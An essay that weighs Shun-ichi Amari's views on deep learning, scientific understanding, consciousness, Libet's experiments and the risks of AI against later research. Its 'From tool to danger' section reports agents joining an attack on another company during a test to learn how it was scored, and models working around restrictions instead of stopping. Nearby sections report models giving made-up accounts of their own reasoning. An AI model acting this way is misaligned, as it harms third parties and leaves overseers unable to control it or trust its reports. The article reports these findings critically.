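Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named this pattern double descent in 2019. As parameters increase, error on new examples first falls, then rises to a peak near the point where the model can just fit every training example, and then falls again. A model at the peak has only one way to fit the data, which may be extreme. Suppose a single training example has a feature with the value 0.1, and the right answer is 1. A model with one weight must set it to 10, so it predicts 10 for a new example with the value 1. Suppose the training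 example also has a second feature, with the value 1. Infinitely many pairs of weights now fit, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the smallest pair, about 0.10 and 0.99. For a new example with both features at 1, the model predicts 1.09 instead of 10.

The 2019 preface also describes a discovery that pleased Amari because it involves random networks, his old subject. If a network is large enough and starts with random weights, an excellent solution lies very close to the starting point, so training hardly has to change the weights.

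Theory has therefore begun to catch up, although double descent explains less about today's language models than about image classifiers. Developers usually train language models on more word fragments than the models have weights, so P is smaller than N. Theory still needs to explain why the performance of these models improves so steadily with size. Amari's slides list this scaling law as an empirical rule, alongside emergence, the appearance in large models of abilities that smaller ones lack. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that some of these abilities seem to appear suddenly because of all-or-nothing scoring, and that a finer measure shows gradual improvement.

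### Smaller systems and a role for Japan

In the 2025 article, Amari argues that if theorists could explain why large systems work, engineers should be able to get similar performance from much smaller ones, which would use little power and could run on a factory floor. He thinks Japan should be good at this kind of work but cannot compete on size. In 2018 he said that Japan's public spending on AI was a tenth or a hundredth of what others spent, and less than Google's alone. He called it foolish to tell Japanese scientists to copy Google or give up basic research. The Taiwanese outlet SUN Media reported that he was repeating the advice in October 2026, but it names no original interview.

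A good theory might not lead to smaller systems, because it might show that the size is necessary. The best precedent is encouraging but did not come from theory. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and concluded that existing models were too large for the amount of text they had learned from. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, outperformed one with 280 billion that had used about the same computing power. Small models are also beating large ones in molecular biology, according to a summary of the 2026 AI Index in an August paper from Japan's science ministry.

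Japanese policy has moved partly in Amari's direction. MEXT's June draft, *Science for AI／Science of AI の推進について* (2026), says Japan must understand AI and lead research on it as well as use it. However, the ministry's reasons include strategic autonomy, which can also justify building large models. At the Tokyo event where Schmidhuber spoke, Sakana AI's chief executive, David Ha, said intelligence comes from constraints and adding ever more data and computing power is not the only way forward. The company also announced there that it would train its own language models from scratch, starting with a small one planned for spring 2027.

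### Kepler and Newton

Amari's best-known argument about the limits of AI uses an example from astronomy. In the 2018 version, he argues that a network trained on records of the sky could probably predict the next eclipse easily, but would not produce Kepler's laws, let alone Newton's mechanics. Newton's mechanics required someone to develop concepts such as force and acceleration and see that the relations between them govern the world. Amari called the deep learning of the day "mere phenomenology", meaning that it describes what happens without explaining it.

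Kepler's third law shows the difference. For each body in the table, r is its average distance from whatever it orbits, in units of the Earth's distance from the Sun, and T is the time it takes to complete one orbit, in years.

| Body | Circles | r | T | r³/T² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | Sun | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Mars | Sun | 1.524 | 1.881 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | Sun | 5.203 | 11.86 | 1.00 |
| Io | Jupiter | 0.00282 | 0.00484 | 0.00096 |

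Kepler found that the last column, r³/T², is the same for every planet. Newton could show that if gravity weakens with the square of the distance, this number equals GM/4π², where M is the mass of the central body and G is a constant. The figure for Io therefore means that Jupiter has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass. Nobody could have worked that out from a table of planets without the concept of mass.

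By 2025 Amari had softened the argument. He still says that AI could easily predict eclipses, and he praises Kepler's discovery that orbits are elliptical, but he no longer says that a computer couldn't make that discovery. He says only that Newton's leap would be difficult for today's AI. In this version, curiosity about why the orbits are ellipses led people from Kepler to Newton. The 2026 slides add a Japanese idiom for understanding, 腑に落ちる, used when something finally makes sense deep down.

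He also concedes in 2025 that hardly any humans make such leaps. One genius in a century does, and everyone else learns the result as part of their culture. This weakens the case for using such leaps as a test of understanding, since almost every physicist would fail. A student who uses Newton's formula to calculate Jupiter's mass surely understands something about gravity without having invented the formula. A fairer test is whether a system that has learned to predict orbits can use what it learned to answer a different question about them.

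### Testing machines on orbits

Keyon Vafa and colleagues ran this test in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a network with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary motion, and it learned to predict the next positions almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to give the force on a planet, and searched for the formula that best described its answers. They found nonsensical formulas instead of Newton's law, and the formulas changed from one sample of solar systems to another. Several leading language models of the time also failed to infer the right law from examples of the forces, although all of them could no doubt have stated it.

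This is good evidence for Amari's claim that prediction does not require understanding, but the result seems to depend on how the network was built. Ziming Liu and colleagues replied in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) by making three changes. They had the network predict positions as continuous quantities instead of choosing from a list of cells, and they added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. With these two changes, the network learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also let it see only the most recent positions, it could no longer fit a whole curve, and it developed an internal representation of force. But the researchers had supplied an important part of Newton's approach themselves, the assumption that the next state depends only on the present one.

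You-Le Fang and colleagues at Peking University took a different approach with *AI-Newton* (2025), a program that proposes concepts and looks for formulas connecting them. They gave it noisy data from 46 simulated experiments with objects such as balls and springs, but no physical concepts beyond basics such as position and time. It arrived at mass, for example, by comparing how far different balls stretch the same spring. In a typical run it built up about 90 concepts and 50 general laws, among them Newton's second law and universal gravitation. This is the kind of concept-making that Amari thought was missing. But people chose the experiments, already knowing that there were simple laws to find. Newton also had help, from Galileo's work on motion and Kepler's on orbits, so the difference is in how much help each had.

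An example from Schmidhuber's talk supports Amari. In 1801 Carl Friedrich Gauss predicted where the asteroid Ceres would reappear after it had passed behind the Sun, and Schmidhuber compares this to a language model predicting the next word. But astronomers had followed Ceres for only about six weeks. Gauss needed so little data because he had the right concept and assumed that the orbit was a Keplerian ellipse.

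### Mathematical proofs

AI's results in mathematics in autumn 2026 are a harder case for Amari. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) presents a proof by its models of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves open since 1991. The proof also settles two other central conjectures in analysis. In November OpenAI released a proof that the work needed to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers grows as n to the power 9/4. Andreas Maier reported that month that many researchers had expected the power to be 2. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, came the same month.

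None of this is phenomenology, because a proof shows why a statement must be true. Experts had failed to find these proofs for decades, so it would be surprising if the AI systems had needed no new ideas. But people had already stated each problem precisely, with a clear standard of success, whereas nobody gave Newton the question in terms of force and mass. The AI systems could also draw on a great deal of earlier work. In November, Michael Douglas, David Gross and three other experts accepted another of OpenAI's proofs, on the quantum theory behind the strong nuclear force, but said it lacked proper credit for the human work it relied on.

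Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal had already distinguished solving from understanding in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026). They accept that AI can solve major problems, but say that mathematicians want understanding and that solutions are only a proxy for it. They are mainly concerned with what people learn from the proofs, so they don't settle whether the machines understand anything. Amari's remark about culture suggests a way to judge these results. If mathematicians find concepts in the new proofs and use them on other problems, as physicists did with force and mass, it will be hard to maintain that AI cannot make this kind of leap.

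## Consciousness, emotion and the control of machines

Amari treats understanding as only one part of having a mind, which in his 2025 article also includes consciousness, joy, anger and sorrow. He thinks whether a machine could have any of these depends on why humans have them, so he starts with evolution.

### Why consciousness might have evolved

Amari argued in 2018 that consciousness began with people's explicit knowledge of their own intentions. Early humans worked together, which required them to tell one another what they intended to do, and they could do that only if they first knew it explicitly themselves. In his account, language then developed to convey intentions, logic came from the rules for connecting words, and mathematics followed. He qualified the central steps with "probably" in 2018 but had dropped the word by 2025. He also thinks emotion has a social origin, because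 joy and sorrow win sympathy and bind a group together.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that telling others about a plan requires being aware of it. A honeybee's dance tells other bees where to find food, and few people think the bee must first reflect on its plans. People can describe plans for things that don't exist yet, so the parts of the brain that produce speech must have access to those plans. But that doesn't explain why having access feels like anything.

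The timing is also a problem if consciousness includes simple experiences such as pain. In *Consciousness Demystified* (Japanese edition, Keiso Shobo, 2020), Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt write that most scientists in the field think conscious animals evolved from simpler, unconscious ones. They date the first conscious animals to more than 500 million years ago, long before humans cooperated. Amari's account works better as a theory of self-awareness. Michael Tomasello's comparisons of children and apes give it some support, since one-year-olds point at things to inform other people, while chimpanzees hardly ever do this for one another.

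In a 2006 essay, the robotics engineer Takashi Maeno proposed a different origin, that consciousness may have arisen for episodic memory, the memory of particular events. In his theory, the conscious mind follows what the rest of the brain has done and makes it into a single story to remember, but doesn't make decisions itself. Such a story would be useful even to a solitary animal. Amari agrees that the brain decides before awareness comes, and cites an experiment by the physiologist Benjamin Libet as evidence.

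### What Libet measured

Amari's retelling differs a good deal from the experiment that Libet and his colleagues published in 1983. *Stimulus-dependent deliberation process leading to a specific motor action* gives the original design and timings.

| | Amari's retelling | Libet's experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Press a button to stop a clock's second hand at a place of your choice | Flex your hand whenever you want to |
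| Clock | Ordinary second hand | Dot that circles every 2.56 seconds |
| Reported decision | 5 or 6 seconds before the press | 0.2 seconds before the movement |
| Brain activity begins | Well before the reported decision | 0.55 seconds before the movement |

The brain activity is the readiness potential, a slow change in voltage that scalp electrodes pick up before a voluntary movement. Libet concluded that the brain starts the movement unconsciously. The gap he found is only about a third of a second, or a seventh of a turn of the dot, and measuring it depends on people judging the dot's position while also watching for their own urge to move.

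Libet also asked his participants not to plan ahead, which rules out deciding to stop the hand at 9 and then waiting for it. Amari's timings are closer to those in a 2008 brain-scanning experiment by Chun Siong Soon, John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues. Several seconds before a person reported deciding which of two buttons to press, they could predict the choice with about 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

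In 2012 Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene offered a different explanation of the readiness potential. In their model, activity x in the brain's movement areas changes by

dx = (I − kx) dt + noise

where I is a weak constant push towards moving and k is the rate at which activity leaks away. A movement starts when x reaches a threshold. Suppose I is 0.1, k is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.3. Without noise, x would settle at 0.2 and the person would never move. With noise, x wanders around 0.2 and eventually crosses 0.3 by chance. Researchers see the readiness potential by averaging many recordings, lined up at the moment of movement. Activity must climb before it can cross a threshold, so the average shows a smooth rise, even if nothing in the brain had decided anything half a second earlier. The model fits the recordings well, and in it the decision comes at the crossing, close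 to the time that people report.

Later work complicates both explanations. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (2018), Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues compared people who chose when to skip a trial with people who skipped on instruction. Brain activity became more consistent from trial to trial before the free choices, which suggests some real preparation. The noise model could reproduce this only if the noise shrank before a movement. In 2019 Uri Maoz and colleagues had people decide which of two charities would receive $1,000. The readiness potential was largely absent before these choices, although it appeared when the choice made no difference. This is hard to reconcile with Amari's claim that the important decisions are the ones that reach awareness.

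The participants had also agreed in advance to move. *The performance of mind* (2026) argues that the conscious decision therefore came before the readiness potential, and that only awareness of the exact timing came later. So Libet's experiment is weak evidence that the brain decides before the person knows. But the noise model doesn't establish a role for conscious choice either. As *From Freedom From to Freedom To* points out, if chance determines when activity crosses the threshold, it is unclear what the conscious decision to move at that moment contributes.

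### Postdiction

Amari's theory depends more on what happens after a decision. Walking would be too slow if people had to be aware of every step, so the brain sends most of its results straight to the muscles. When a decision does become conscious, a person can check it against other information, revise it, cancel it or explain it to someone else. Amari calls this postdiction, as distinct from prediction, the forward-looking process that made the decision. He adds that people mostly use postdiction to reassure themselves that they were right.

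There is good evidence for the self-justifying part. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photos of faces, asked which face they found more attractive, then handed them the chosen photo and asked why. Sometimes the experimenter secretly handed over the other photo. People noticed at most about a quarter of these swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by pointing to a feature that only the face they had rejected had.

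People can also cancel a decision. *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain* (2025) notes that Libet believed in a conscious veto. In 2016 Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues had a computer detect the readiness potential and then give a stop signal, and people could still cancel the movement until about 0.2 seconds before it began. Amari says that the power to cancel puts free will, in a sense, above the original decision. But he also says that the brain calculates everything people do, which would include the veto. The two statements are consistent if free will is a second calculation that uses more information.

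### Can a robot feel?

Amari thinks a robot could easily learn to model human feelings. It would need such a model to predict how people will behave, and could then act pleased or sad at the right moments. People empathise so readily that they would believe it understood them. But the robot would only be pretending, based on cold calculation. It would never be too sad to work, and Amari concludes in 2025 that it is better off without a mind.

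His example of human irrationality is the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide 100,000 yen, and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Someone who refuses 30,000 yen because it seems unfair that the other player would keep 70,000 gives up money.

Refusing a low offer out of anger is irrational if the players never meet again, but in his 2019 slides Amari also mentions reputation and asks whether the game is really between two people. Suppose that refusing once leads other players to offer 50,000 yen from then on. After three games the person who refused has 100,000 yen, while someone who always accepted 30,000 has 90,000, so anger can be profitable. A robot could calculate the value of its reputation without being angry, so Amari may still be right that it doesn't need emotion. But in this example emotion looks more like an evolved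 solution to a problem that engineers can solve differently than like a defect.

Amari claims that today's AI has no mind, that AI will not acquire one automatically, and that people may be able to implant one. His evidence about today's AI is thin. One of the 2026 slides shows ChatGPT answering that it has no consciousness, but a chatbot's answer to this question depends heavily on how its developers trained it. He thinks AI will not acquire a mind by itself because human minds came from social evolution. That is a real difference, although language models learn from a vast record of human social life.

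Functionalists would reject Amari's distinction between feeling and pretending. They define a mental state by its function, so a system in which something performs the full function of sadness is sad. A philosophy book from Keiso Shobo (2026) opens with a standard reply to views like this. A robot that detects a red light and stops behaves as a person would, yet hardly anyone would call it conscious. The example is a weak objection, though, because stopping is only a small part of what a conscious person does at a red light.

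Amari can answer that pretending to be sad has different effects from being sad. Grief disturbs a person's sleep, memory and work, whereas a robot acting sad may change little except its display. This is a good answer for simple robots, but it accepts the functionalists' standard. If engineers built a robot whose sadness disrupted everything else it did, Amari would need another reason to deny that it was sad. He does stress that each person has a single, irreplaceable life, unlike a robot with a backup copy. That difference might explain why the robot's feelings would differ from a person's, but it does not explain why the robot would have none.

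The 2019 slides contain another possible answer, Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a system affect one another. In one version on the slides, the measure Φ is the information lost by describing a system as if its parts were disconnected. Suppose two units are each on or off at random. If each copies the other's last state, a description without the connections loses two bits, so Φ is 2. If each keeps its own state, Φ is 0. Under this theory, a computer could behave exactly like a person without being conscious, because its circuits are connected differently from a brain's. More than 100 researchers signed a letter in 2023 calling the theory pseudoscience. Amari doesn't fully commit to it in the slides, where he calls integration a necessary condition but puts a question mark after "sufficient".

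### Can AI tell when its answer is wrong?

In August 2025 Amari said that a conscious AI would know what it was about to answer and, if the answer felt wrong, would use other information to reconsider. He said that current AI could not do this, but that it could probably check and refine an answer before giving it.

AI was already doing this kind of checking. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model trained on mathematics and similar problems, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. The model learned to write longer solutions, go back over its steps and try other approaches. One solution broke off with "wait" and started again. During training, the model's score on a hard American mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71%. Nobody had programmed it to reconsider, so the result also counts against the idea that such functions never appear automatically. Amari's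 doubts fit slightly older models better. When Jie Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 in 2023 to review its answers to school mathematics problems, its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5%.

It is harder to test whether anything in an AI corresponds to an answer feeling wrong. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, describes one method. The experimenter finds the pattern of activity that represents a concept, such as text in capital letters, adds it to the model's activity and asks whether the model notices an injected thought. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept correctly about 20% of the time. It often did so before the concept had affected its writing, so it could not have inferred the answer from its own words. Lindsey warns that further details, such as a description of the thought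 as "overly intense", may be made up. A follow-up, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), guards against lucky guesses by telling the model that half the trials have no injection and by checking whether it names the right concept.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to what Amari had in mind. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's answer and asked whether it had meant to say that. It usually said no. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activity, it more often said that it had meant the word, and sometimes made up a reason. The model was apparently comparing the word with a record of what it had been about to say.

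Language models also produce justifications after the fact. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, the model's explanation instead described carrying the one, the method taught in school. AI therefore already has a crude and unreliable form of postdiction, though none of these experiments shows that it feels anything.

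### From tool to danger

In 2018 Amari was fairly relaxed about machines turning against people. He said that AI was a tool and would run out of control only if people made it do so. He considered the idea that AI might find humans too stupid to tolerate and adopt a mission to remove them. In his view, AI could never learn such a mission, and people could design one into it but would not. He added that humans are foolish and that their foolishness is what is good about them.

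The emphasis had changed by 20 April 2026, when Amari spoke at an Engineering Academy of Japan symposium on generative AI and ethics, which Hideaki Koizumi (2026) introduced in *「生成AIと倫理 II」 開催趣旨*. On one slide, Amari listed "AI with a mind" among the dangers on the way to a good future, alongside military use and growing inequality. He gave no argument on the slide, so it isn't clear that he has changed his mind. He may just think people are more likely to build such a machine. His own research could lead to one, since he said in 2018 that AI ought to have postdiction, and in the 2026 slides he mentioned a "postdiction robot" as a machine with consciousness. He also counted a sense of mission as part of the human mind, so a machine with a similar mind might acquire the kind of goal he once ruled out.

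Recent incidents suggest that a machine doesn't need a mind to cause trouble. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, August 2026) found that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had joined an attack on another company during a test, apparently to learn how the test was scored. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) reported that Anthropic's own models had often worked around restrictions instead of stopping. Amari's claim that AI runs out of control only through people now seems too simple. People built these systems and set their tasks, as he would point out, but nobody asked for the attack.

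### Work, play and civilisation

Amari has said since at least 2018 that nobody can stop AI, so the question is whether society can control it. He said the same about gene editing that year, but the comparison is doubtful. Three months later the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, and a Chinese court eventually sent him to prison. Governments can restrain a technology when few people profit from it. AI is harder to restrain because, as Amari says, large companies and states are competing for dominance.

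Amari expects AI to take many jobs and is happy for it to. But he objects to the idea that people could then live on a basic income and do nothing else, which he calls the domestication of humanity. He argues that people enjoy work and that domesticated people would rebel. Trials of basic income give his view of work some support. In an American trial that reported in 2024, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, and on average they worked only about 1.3 hours a week less than people who received $50 a month. But they knew the money would end, and employers still needed their work.

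Amari would like work and play to become the same thing, with people living as amateur scientists, artists, farmers and athletes. He doesn't say how they would earn a living. A basic income is an obvious answer, and he objects only to giving people money and nothing else to live for.

He is less hopeful about getting there. Militaries already use AI to kill people, he writes in 2025, and the gap between rich and poor will grow without limit if nothing changes. In 2018 he wrote that civilisation was one step from collapse, mainly because earlier civilisations had fallen and he had a low opinion of current politicians, which is weak support for a forecast. There is better evidence for his worry about people losing the ability to think. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Those with an ordinary chatbot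 solved 48% more practice problems than students without AI, but scored 17% lower on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. In his 2026 slides, Amari similarly calls for schools to produce people who use AI, rather than people whom AI uses.
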